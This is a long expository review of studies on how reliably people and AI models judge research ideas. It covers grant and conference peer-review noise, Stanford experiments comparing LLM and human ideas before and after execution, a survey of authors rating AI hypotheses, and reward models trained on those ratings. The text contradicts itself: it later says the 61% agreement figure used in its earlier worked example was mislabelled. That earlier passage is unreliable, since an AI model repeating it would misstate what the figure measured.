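However, among grants in the top 20 percentiles, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. Both findings can be true because the 15% difference is small compared with the variation between grants. It is about 44 citations on an average of 291, while the standard deviation was 574. An agency that funds thousands of grants will therefore gain a lot from following the scores, but someone choosing between two good proposals will gain very little. The data also don't show what the rejected proposals would have produced, and citations are only a proxy for scientific value.

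### How evaluators mark novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that comes closest to grading hypotheses. A US medical school invited proposals for research on endocrine-related disease. The 150 proposals averaged about six pages and were essentially hypotheses at this stage. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

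To measure novelty without asking anyone's opinion, the researchers had a librarian tag each proposal with standard medical keywords. They then counted the keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 are new, half of its pairs are new.

The most novel proposal had an estimated score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, the author's record and features such as the number of figures. A little novelty raised scores, and the drop came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals.

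This is a large effect, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues argue that a hidden flaw in the novel proposals is unlikely to explain the effect, because adding more controls generally strengthened it. But the adjusted estimate uses only 689 scores, which cover roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. New keyword pairs are also a crude measure, because an unusual combination can be silly.

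It is also unclear whether the low marks were a mistake. Very novel proposals may really be worse on average, and Boudreau and colleagues say they can't rule this out. To show bias, someone would have to fund some of the low-scoring novel proposals and see how they turned out.

The random assignment gives firmer evidence that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field. The closest and most distant evaluators differed by about one point. The researchers think this is because specialists notice more problems. So a proposal's score depends partly on who reads it, even if every reader is competent and honest.

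### What noisy grading costs

Suppose a laboratory can test only one of its 100 ideas, so it asks one reviewer to score them all and picks the top-scoring idea. How much does it lose because the reviewer is unreliable?

Let $a$ be the share of pairs of ideas in which two reviewers prefer the same one. If scores are normally distributed without ties and the two reviewers are equally reliable, the correlation between their scores is

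$$r = \sin\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

This works because a preference between two ideas is the sign of the difference in their scores. For two normal variables with correlation $r$, the signs match with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

Scientists agreed about AI hypotheses based on their own papers $a = 61\%$ of the time, which gives an $r$ of about 0.34. If each score combines a quality both reviewers respond to with an error that is independent between them, each reviewer's scores have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.34}$, or about 0.58, with the shared quality.

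The best of 100 ideas is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a perfect grader would find it. The single reviewer's favourite is on average $0.58 \times 2.51$, or about 1.46, standard deviations above the mean. An idea at 1.46 beats about 93% of the others, while one at 2.51 beats more than 99%. Choosing a noisy reviewer's favourite is therefore far better than picking at random, but it loses about 40% of the possible gain.

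More reviewers help. The average of $k$ reviewers correlates $\sqrt{kr/(1+(k-1)r)}$ with the shared quality, which gives these results:

| Ideas | Reviewers per idea | Total reviews | Average quality of the chosen idea (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.29 |
| 100 | Perfect grader | – | 2.51 |

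Language models have made it easy to generate 1,000 ideas instead of 100. But under these assumptions, a laboratory does better if three people read each of 100 ideas than if one person reads each of 1,000, and it needs only 300 reviews instead of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that quality is normally distributed, so it understates the loss from missing the best ideas if a few are enormously more valuable than the rest. More importantly, it treats quality as whatever opinion the reviewers share, and that opinion may be wrong. If shared opinion correlated only 0.5 with the real value of testing an idea, and reviewers' individual errors were unrelated to that value, every gain in the table would halve, and even a grader that measured shared opinion perfectly would gain only 1.25.

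### What averaging removes

Averaging reviewers' scores reduces random error. If one reviewer was tired and another skipped the appendix, their mistakes tend to cancel, and with 100 independent reviewers the random error is a tenth as large as with one. A conference can also correct fairly easily for consistently harsh or lenient marking by estimating each reviewer's usual level and subtracting it, as NeurIPS did in 2014. After that correction, about half of the remaining variation in individual scores was shared by a paper's reviewers, and the other half was specific to the individual reviewer.

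Two such reviewers should correlate at about 0.50, and the averages of two independent groups of three should correlate at about 0.75. The actual committees' averages correlated at only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.50 and 0.55 as consistent, but the first figure is for single reviewers and the second is for averages. One possible explanation for the low correlation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so their errors were not independent. Discussion can have this effect. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) found that it increased agreement within panels but not between them. Averaging three reviewers who have talked may therefore reduce error less than averaging three independent ones.

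Averaging scores from more reviewers does not remove a bias they all share. If all reviewers give very novel proposals one point too few, the average of 100 reviewers will also be one point too low, even though it will look very precise. Boudreau and colleagues make this point about their own result, and suggest coaching evaluators or showing them a separate measure of novelty. A model trained on such scores could learn to stop proposing unusual ideas.

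Averaging doesn't resolve differences in values either. If half the reviewers care mainly about feasibility and half about importance, a bold but difficult proposal might get 3 from the first group and 9 from the second, while a routine one gets 6 from everybody. Both average 6. Adding reviewers in the same proportions would leave them tied, and changing the proportions would decide the winner. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and letting the programme committee agree on the weights, which at least makes the weights visible to everyone.

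Cortes and Lawrence also see an advantage in some inconsistency, because when reviewers make different mistakes, no type of paper fails everywhere. They traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other conferences and journals. These papers' authors benefited from a second opinion, which would help much less if every venue used the same reviewers or the same AI model.

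## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

Funders rarely pay for the proposals they reject, so their records can't show how those proposals would have turned out. Two linked studies at Stanford University avoided this problem by choosing at random which proposals to carry out. In 2024, researchers scored short project proposals, some written by other researchers and some by a language model. A year later, 43 researchers had carried out the selected proposals, and reviewers scored the finished work.

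### Scoring the proposals

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared ideas about prompting, which means wording instructions to a language model to improve its performance. Prompting projects are quick and need little hardware, so the ideas could realistically be carried out later. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write one proposal within ten days, with $1,000 bonuses for the five highest-scoring proposals. The writers chose among seven topics, including factual accuracy, coding and social bias.

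The study paired each human proposal with one on the same topic from an AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 brief ideas per topic and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then compared these in pairs over five rounds and ranked them by number of wins. One of the researchers also picked a separate set of 49 AI ideas by hand, 17 of which the system had also selected.

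All the proposals followed one template, which included a step-by-step experiment plan. A language model rewrote them in a uniform style, and one of the researchers checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the others were right half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

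The average novelty score was 4.86 out of 10 for the human ideas, 5.62 for the AI ideas selected by the system and 5.78 for the AI ideas selected by hand. The AI lead was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.10 with feasibility.

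Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI entries were the top-ranked few out of thousands, so the study did not quite compare a person's best idea with a model's best. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the result as a comparison of two ways of generating and selecting ideas. That comparison is still useful, because a model can easily generate thousands of ideas, which no person can do.

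Reviewers also agreed less about these proposals than reviewers usually do about finished papers. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half and checked how well one half's scores matched the other half's choice of the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024.

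### Carrying them out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), each participant named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether it came from an AI or a person. Twenty-four people completed AI ideas and 19 completed human ones. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. They could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method, and each wrote a four-page paper and submitted the code. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 blind reviews, using a form much like the earlier one.

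| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas: before | After | Change | Human ideas: before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The "effectiveness" score was a prediction in the first round and a judgement of actual results in the second. The AI ideas led on all four measures in the first round and trailed on all four in the second. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 means rejection at a major conference and 6 means just good enough.

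The two groups' scores changed by statistically different amounts on every measure, but their final scores did not differ significantly on any. On excitement, for example, the AI ideas began 1.25 points ahead and ended 0.59 behind, so they lost 1.84 points relative to the human ideas. With only 43 projects, a difference of 1.84 was large enough to be statistically significant, but a difference of 0.59 was not.

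Another reason Si and colleagues give is that comparing each idea with itself removes the variation in quality between ideas. That would help if ideas with high first scores also tended to get high second scores, but they didn't. Subtracting one unrelated score from another gives a result noisier than either score, by about 40% if both are equally noisy. The test worked because the effect was three times as large.

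So the study gives good evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better. The human lead becomes significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately. But the four or five reviewers of each project all saw the same results, so one human idea that happened to work well could raise several scores. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, reports that reviewers rated the finished human projects higher, which is true of the averages but omits this uncertainty.

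### First scores and final scores

The first scores were almost useless for choosing which idea to test, because high-scoring ideas did not reliably do better than low-scoring ones once they were carried out. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 and 0.21. The human group's stable averages are therefore misleading, because the scores of individual human ideas rose and fell in ways the first reviewers had not predicted.

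These correlations are imprecise. With 24 AI ideas, the 95% range for the overall score runs from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the first scores may have had some modest predictive value. Reviewer noise also lowers any correlation. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.34, as in the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 ideas, and each idea has two reviews before execution and four after, the two averages would correlate at only about 0.58 even if each idea's quality stayed the same. But 0.58 is well above the range for the AI ideas and slightly above the range for human ideas, which ends at 0.57, so noise of that size probably doesn't fully explain the low correlations.

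### What the first reviewers missed

The first reviewers had to imagine the results, and many assumed an idea would work when they scored it. One reviewer of an AI proposal for reducing social bias called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and said that if the method failed, there might be no paper. After the ideas were carried out, nearly all reviewers considered the measured performance. For an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a reviewer justified a low overall score by noting that the method did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

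The second group of reviewers also noticed comparisons with only the simplest existing methods, unusual metrics, missing analysis and high computing requirements. Some of these problems were probably visible in the original experiment plans. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, according to the person who carried out the project. A more careful first review could have caught such faults, but it could not have shown whether an untested method would beat the existing ones.

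The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment does not make an idea less new. Perhaps reviewers saw from a working version that some impressive-sounding methods were ordinary. Disappointing results may also have made reviewers less generous about everything. Changes in an idea's novelty score correlated at 0.74 with changes in its excitement score, which fits both explanations.

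### Other reasons the AI scores could have fallen

The people who carried out the ideas might have made them worse by changing them. On average they made 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one, mostly to datasets, the language models tested and prompt wording. Reviewers judged both groups about equally faithful to the original proposals. The most damaging change was replacing planned human evaluations with automatic ones, which happened to six AI ideas and no human ideas. One of these proposals had excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs. The person who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised that change.

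Leaving out those six ideas makes the difference between the groups slightly larger, so the replacements do not explain it. The need for replacements may also reflect the quality of the ideas, because both people and the model were told to propose projects that would fit into three months, and people did this better. Effort is harder to rule out as an explanation. People working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for human ideas, and nobody knows what difference another 19 hours would have made. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, almost all for personal reasons, which also weakens the random assignment a little.

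Different people reviewed the ideas in the two rounds, but a harsher second group would have lowered the scores of human and AI ideas alike. Using the same reviewers would not have removed the noise. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University each scored one idea from a recent paper in their field twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their overall scores was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect consistency. A researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance, so there is no sign that scientists generally become harsher when they see an idea again.

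Reviewers may also expect more of a finished paper than of a proposal. The scores for human ideas suggest that they do, since the overall score fell by 0.63 while the others barely changed. If the stricter standard lowered the overall score of AI ideas by the same 0.63, it explains about a third of their fall and none of the difference between the groups. It could explain more if reviewers penalised faults that were more common in AI proposals, such as poorly chosen comparisons, but then they would have been responding to real weaknesses.

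Regression toward the mean is a more serious alternative explanation. If the AI ideas that people carried out had first scored high by luck, their scores would have fallen on a second look even without any experiments. Their mean excitement score was 5.65, compared with 5.18 for all 49 ideas in the system's selection, while the human ideas that people carried out averaged 4.40, compared with 4.56 for all 49. If luck fully explained both gaps, the AI ideas would fall by 0.47 and the human ideas would rise by 0.16, for a total of 0.63, or about a third of the observed difference of 1.84. By the same calculation, luck would explain about a tenth of the difference for novelty and nearly half for the overall score. It would explain less if the comparison were with the hand-picked AI ideas, which had higher averages.

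How the AI system selected its ideas may matter more. Its ranker and the first reviewers both judged proposals by their text alone. If both rated proposals higher for the same superficial features, such as an ambitious-sounding method, picking the winners from hundreds of candidates would raise the reviewers' scores without improving the ideas. This would be a mild case of overoptimisation, and the advantage would disappear once somebody ran the experiments. The studies can't confirm this, because nobody carried out a random sample of the ideas the system had ranked low.

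### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024, so the comparison between AI and human ideas is out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists both Stanford studies among tests that researchers ran only once, on models from 2024 and 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat in which people carry out ideas from newer models alongside human ideas.

There is some evidence that newer models still favour certain kinds of idea. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers had probably built on. Connecting separate lines of work was the main motivation for 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of each model's ideas. This shows a difference in variety rather than quality, and nobody carried out the models' ideas. The comparison is also uneven, because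 the human ideas came from finished papers, whose authors had probably revised them in response to experiments.

In the October 2026 study *rTaste*, Kanke had six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, propose small experiments based on seven new papers. Each model predicted whether its experiments would reach a threshold it had set, and ranked them in groups of five. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank. A panel of AI models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new, which suggests that current models produce many usable ideas. The study included no human ideas or human judges, so it can't show whether the models' ideas are now better than researchers' ideas.

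The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the panel's favourite more often than a random pick, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment they had written first. This is a hard test, because five proposals from one model about one paper may be nearly equal in value, just as successful grant applications are hard to tell apart.

Reaching the threshold was also a poor measure of an experiment's worth. Four groups of agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three experiments passed because their threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed because its threshold was 8.

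### How far the weak predictions generalise

The finding that first scores were only weakly linked to results is less likely to be out of date than the comparison of AI and human ideas. The link was also weak for the human-written ideas, and a better model would not necessarily help a person predict how an experiment will turn out. But the finding rests on 43 projects in one area of computer science. Results for prompting methods may be unusually hard to predict, since people often have little theory to explain why one wording works better than another. In the much larger NIH data, reviewers' scores did predict later output, although only weakly for individual grants.

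Other studies suggest that the answer depends on which quality people try to judge. In MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research competitions, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06 between a method's rated novelty and its performance. The novelty ratings could still be accurate, since a new method can work badly, but they were a poor guide to performance. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind test with 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing a version that had been carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs.

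Feasibility may be easier to judge in advance. Vasu, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *HARPA*, compared proposals from their own AI system with proposals from the system in the first Stanford study. Experts rated the new system's proposals 0.78 points more feasible on a ten-point scale. An AI agent then successfully ran 20 of 40 proposals from the new system and 11 of 40 from the older one. Success meant only that the agent ran the experiment faithfully and without errors, and two systems are too few to establish a general pattern. Still, feasibility depends largely on things the proposal states, such as its data and equipment, whereas whether the method works depends on facts nobody knows yet. Models can increasingly run such experiments themselves, as *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) found for machine learning, so developers can also train them on the results.

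## Thousands of scientists rate AI hypotheses based on their own papers

The Stanford reviewers judged ideas from one area of computer science. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey covering biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They gave 26 language models the puzzle behind each paper, asked for new hypotheses, and invited the paper's authors to rate them.

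### Hiding the authors' answers from the models

The researchers had to give the models each paper's question without its answer, so they had o3-mini, itself one of the 26 models, prepare each paper. It extracted the author's hypotheses from the full text. It then used the introduction and the review of earlier work to write a short statement of the puzzle and the facts needed to understand it.

One example concerns small loans to poor borrowers. The context is that some lenders lend to groups whose members are all responsible if one defaults, and borrowers often repay these loans more reliably than individual ones. The puzzle is why, and the human hypothesis is that group members watch each other and put social pressure on anyone who might not pay.

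Sometimes a puzzle gives away the hypothesis, as in "does A increase B?" To catch such cases, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase each of 1,000 human hypotheses in 20 ways, and used a language model to score how similar in meaning each version was to the original, with 1 meaning identical. About 95% of the rephrasings scored above 0.82, so the researchers discarded any context or puzzle with a sentence that scored above 0.82 against the author's hypothesis.

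This filter removes restatements but not hints. In the loan example, the context mentions that members are responsible for each other's debts, which points fairly directly to peer pressure. That may be acceptable, since the human author presumably started from the same facts.

The models might also have seen the papers in training. Bao and colleagues left out the preprint site arXiv partly because training datasets usually include it. They also searched a sample of one public dataset for text from 8,000 of the papers and found no real matches. The sample was only about 0.3% of the dataset, but a random sample of that size should have included roughly 27 of the papers if the dataset had contained all 8,000. The check is weaker evidence about the private datasets used to train commercial models. Two of the 26 systems could also search the web, where the preprints were freely available.

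### What the authors rated

Each author received five AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. At least two came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and at least two from ordinary chat models. Authors first had to pass a short test, which asked, for example, whether it is more probable that exercise reduces heart disease or that two litres of soda a day improve memory. They then gave each hypothesis three scores from 1 to 9:

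- **Novelty:** 1 means that the hypothesis rephrases the context. 9 means that it follows an unconventional path and could have impactful implications if confirmed.
- **Feasibility:** 1 means that nobody could measure the variables. 9 means that the author can readily imagine an experiment.
- **Probability:** 1 means that the hypothesis is incoherent and very likely false, 5 that it is equally likely to be true or false, and 9 that it is highly likely to be true.

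Finally, authors rated how likely they would be to study each hypothesis for a new paper. This fourth rating, which the researchers call adoption, comes closest to measuring whether a hypothesis is worth testing. The survey had no separate question about importance.

The researchers invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part. The 25,139 sets of ratings came from 5,259 of them, less than 5% of those invited. These raters resembled the other invited scientists in age, citations, publications and previous use of AI, and adjusting for the remaining differences barely changed the results. But the researchers could not compare the two groups' attitudes to AI, which probably influenced who replied.

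### What made authors want to pursue a hypothesis

The main analysis compares each author's five hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't matter if some authors mark more generously than others. With the other ratings held fixed, a hypothesis rated one point higher for probability scored 0.31 points higher on adoption. The corresponding difference was 0.13 points for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

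Suppose an author scores two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gets 8 for probability, 7 for feasibility and 3 for novelty, and hypothesis B gets 4, 6 and 8. Both sets of scores add up to 18, but the coefficients predict that the author will score A about 0.8 points higher on adoption.

Bao and colleagues conclude that scientists are risk-averse. The coefficients are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because even a scientist who cares only about important discoveries should prefer the more probable of two equally important hypotheses. The survey would have needed to measure importance separately to show that scientists are too cautious. The hypotheses rated least probable also include both bold and incoherent ones, and it is sensible to avoid the incoherent ones.

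Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. A hypothesis that was 0.1 closer to the author's on the similarity scale scored about 0.34 points higher for probability and 0.23 higher for feasibility, but 0.32 lower for novelty. Its adoption score was about 0.23 points higher in total, including 0.13 points that those three ratings don't explain.

The researchers call resemblance the strongest single driver of adoption, with a coefficient of 1.28. The coefficient for probability is 0.31, but the two can't be compared directly because they use different scales. The 1.28 is for a full point of similarity, roughly the difference between an unrelated text and an identical one, while the 0.31 is for one step on a nine-point scale.

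The scientists may also have had reasons other than vanity to prefer familiar hypotheses. They had finished their studies, so they knew how their own hypotheses had turned out. If the data supported the peer-pressure explanation of loan repayment, the author had good reason to think a similar hypothesis probable. A similar hypothesis is also more likely to suit the author's equipment and skills.

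### Differences by field and seniority

The preference for probable hypotheses was stronger in biology and medicine, where an extra point for probability was worth about 0.33, than in social science, where it was worth 0.27. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because failed experiments cost more in the life sciences. The difference is small, though, and even social scientists gave probability twice as much weight as novelty.

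Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the AI hypotheses. Social scientists were the least willing, and gave the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. The researchers who ran the study take this as a sign that language models do worst in fields with many competing interpretations. But social scientists may simply judge everyone's ideas more harshly. The ratings can't rule this out, because each scientist rated five AI hypotheses and no human ones.

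Frequently cited scientists were less willing to adopt the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as any less novel, feasible or probable. Most of this effect comes from social science, where the predicted gap in adoption between the least and most cited scientists was 0.51 points, compared with 0.12 in medicine and 0.06 in biology. The paper calls senior researchers' scepticism "well-earned". But if they judged the hypotheses to be as good as other scientists did, they may just have had plenty of their own ideas to pursue.

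### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is a claim that something has no effect, or that two things are unrelated or do not differ. It is worth testing when people expect the opposite. For example, evidence that a popular blood-pressure drug does not prevent strokes could change treatment, while a study showing that shoe size has no effect on blood pressure would not be useful.

Authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to scientists often leaving null results unpublished, so that few appear in the models' training data. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for publishable and novel hypotheses. A model that has learned that journals seldom publish null results could reasonably avoid null hypotheses when given that prompt. Running the same models with a neutral prompt would help separate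 the two explanations.

The researchers also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science and found that the share without any null claims rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that AI caused the rise. In their simulations, losing null findings greatly reduces how much scientists learn overall. This result assumes that human research suppresses 90% of null findings and fully automated research suppresses 98%, which would leave only a fifth as many.

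### How automatic graders compared with the authors

Bao and colleagues gave three LLM judges the same definitions and scales that the scientists had used. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. The judges mostly gave scores slightly above the middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores when appropriate made little difference.

The researchers also tested graders on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, leaving out pairs the author had scored equally. They compared the LLM judges with existing reward models and with a new one they trained on the authors' ratings.

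| Grader | Pairs from | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model for biology | Biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| New reward model for social science | Social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| New general reward model | Biology | 63% | 57% | 64% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing both hypotheses directly | All fields | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing reward model | All fields | 49% | 53% | 55% |
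| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring one hypothesis at a time | All fields | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring one hypothesis at a time | All fields | 30% | 36% | 43% |

Some judges did worse than guessing because they often gave both hypotheses the same score, which could never match the author's preference. For example, a judge that ties on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 30% of the time. Tossing a coin to break the ties would raise that to 50%. So Gemini's 30% on novelty doesn't mean it preferred the less novel hypotheses.

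Asking for a direct comparison removes the ties, and it raised o4-mini Deep Research's score on novelty from 43% to 61%. That is close to the new general reward model's 63%, although the pairs were different. The judges' answers to direct comparisons also changed when the researchers swapped the two hypotheses or reworded the question. All three judges are 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

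Simpler measures of novelty also performed near chance. Most calculate how far a hypothesis departs from the context, for example by counting new word combinations. But a hypothesis that the phases of the moon affect loan repayment would depart far from the context without being interesting. Another measure, perplexity, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Perplexity scores from four models correlated strongly with each other (0.84 to 0.94) but had almost no correlation with the authors' novelty ratings.

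### Training a reward model on the ratings

The new reward models start from Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Training uses the Bradley–Terry method with one addition, a margin that makes strong preferences count for more. If an author preferred hypothesis $a$ to hypothesis $b$ by $m$ points, the training procedure tries to reduce

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b-\lambda m)}}$$

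where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the model's scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin. With $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, a hypothesis that an author scored 8 needs a lead of 2.5 over one scored 3 to reach the same loss as a lead of 0.5 when the author's scores were 6 and 5.

Five hypotheses make ten possible pairs, but the researchers used only four per author. When trained on all ten, the model memorised the examples, getting about 90% of the training pairs right but less than 60% of new ones. Training for individual fields helped in biology and social science, where the researchers had enough ratings. In chemistry, the specialised model scored 48% on feasibility, compared with 59% for the general model.

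A version trained only on novelty was right about novelty for 64% of the biology pairs but near chance on feasibility and probability. This suggests that the scientists rated novelty separately instead of giving their favourite hypotheses high marks for everything.

### Why 69% and 61% are not comparable

To judge whether 69% is good, Bao and colleagues calculated how often conference reviewers agree. They used 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and checked, for pairs of papers from the same conference, whether two sets of reviewers preferred the same paper. Excluding ties, they did 61.0% of the time. This is the figure used in the earlier example of a laboratory with 100 ideas, where it was wrongly described as agreement among scientists rating AI hypotheses.

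The reward model exceeds 61%, but on a different task. The conference reviewers scored whole papers, mostly in computer science, while the biology model predicts which of two short hypotheses an author will find more novel. The comparison is also harder for the reviewers because different people usually scored the two papers, so the weaker paper can come out ahead if its reviewer was more generous. Each author in the survey scored both hypotheses, so their generosity cancels out. The researchers acknowledge this problem and treat 61% as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed.

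The reward model's prompt also includes the author's own hypotheses, which a second reviewer would not have. Authors tended to rate hypotheses unlike their own as more novel, so a grader could beat chance by always picking the one less similar to the author's. None of the study's simple novelty measures used this rule, and it is unclear how close to 69% it would come.

A better benchmark would come from asking two co-authors of the same paper to rate the same five hypotheses independently. If they agreed on 70% of pairs, a model at 69% would predict one author's ratings about as well as the other author's ratings do. If they agreed on 90%, the model would still be far behind. Even a single author would not match their own earlier ratings perfectly, as the Duke University study by Zhang and colleagues showed.

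### Authors as judges of rival hypotheses

Authors know the evidence and methods behind their own papers better than almost anyone, so they notice much that a general panel would miss. They can tell whether a measurement is realistic, and they may know that a hypothesis that seems new failed in another laboratory years ago.

But authors also have a stake in the answer. Suppose a model suggests that group loans work because reliable borrowers choose each other as partners. An author who has argued that they work through peer pressure might give this the same low probability whether they had tested and rejected it or simply because it competes with their published explanation. Independent specialists could rate the same hypotheses after reading the paper, and any consistent difference from the authors' ratings would help show how much the authors' stake matters.

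The reward model's training data leave out the adoption ratings, so the model does not directly learn the authors' caution about what to pursue. It scores novelty, feasibility and probability separately, and a laboratory can weight the scores as it likes. With equal weights, hypotheses A and B from the earlier example would tie.

The individual scores probably still reflect some caution. The survey told authors that a probable hypothesis "should be intuitive", and authors rated hypotheses like their own as more probable. Training a model to increase the probability score would therefore encourage it to write what authors already believe. Training it on the adoption ratings would also teach it the authors' preference for safe projects.

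King recommends keeping a portfolio with both likely, incremental hypotheses and unlikely ones that would matter a great deal if true. Separate scores make this easier, because a laboratory can reserve some experiments for hypotheses with high novelty and low probability. The laboratory would still need someone to judge which of those would matter, since the reward model doesn't score importance.

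## Expert panels on AI safety proposals and political science questions

In two smaller studies from 2026, several specialists judged the same proposals, whereas the survey of preprint authors did not compare two people's ratings of the same hypotheses. One study is about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm, and the other is about American politics.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

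Much AI safety research has no clear test of success, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well language models predict AI safety researchers' preferences. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of short proposals, and a model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead gives models a fixed problem and measures how well they design experiments.

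Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues began with 93 human-written proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship, and had Opus 4.6 work backwards from each one to questions that might have motivated it. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each of these seed questions, and a mostly automatic selection reduced them to three per question. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which probably left proposals of similar quality. That makes it harder for experts to agree, as with the NIH applications that had all won funding.

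The raters were ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them judged the proposals for each seed question:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals alone and scored them from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair talked through its disagreements.
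3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence. Partners did not have to agree.

Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. This is a much better test than checking whether partners agree after talking, because discussion in NIH panels had raised agreement only within each panel.

### What discussion changed

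The table gives the share of comparisons in which a researcher in the other pair preferred the same proposal.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement between the pairs, which stayed near 50%. Agreement rose only for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%. These judgements made up 58 of the 285 comparisons after discussion, and one researcher supplied 30 of the 58. Even if all 58 were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 68% would run from about 56% to 80%, so the rise could easily be chance.

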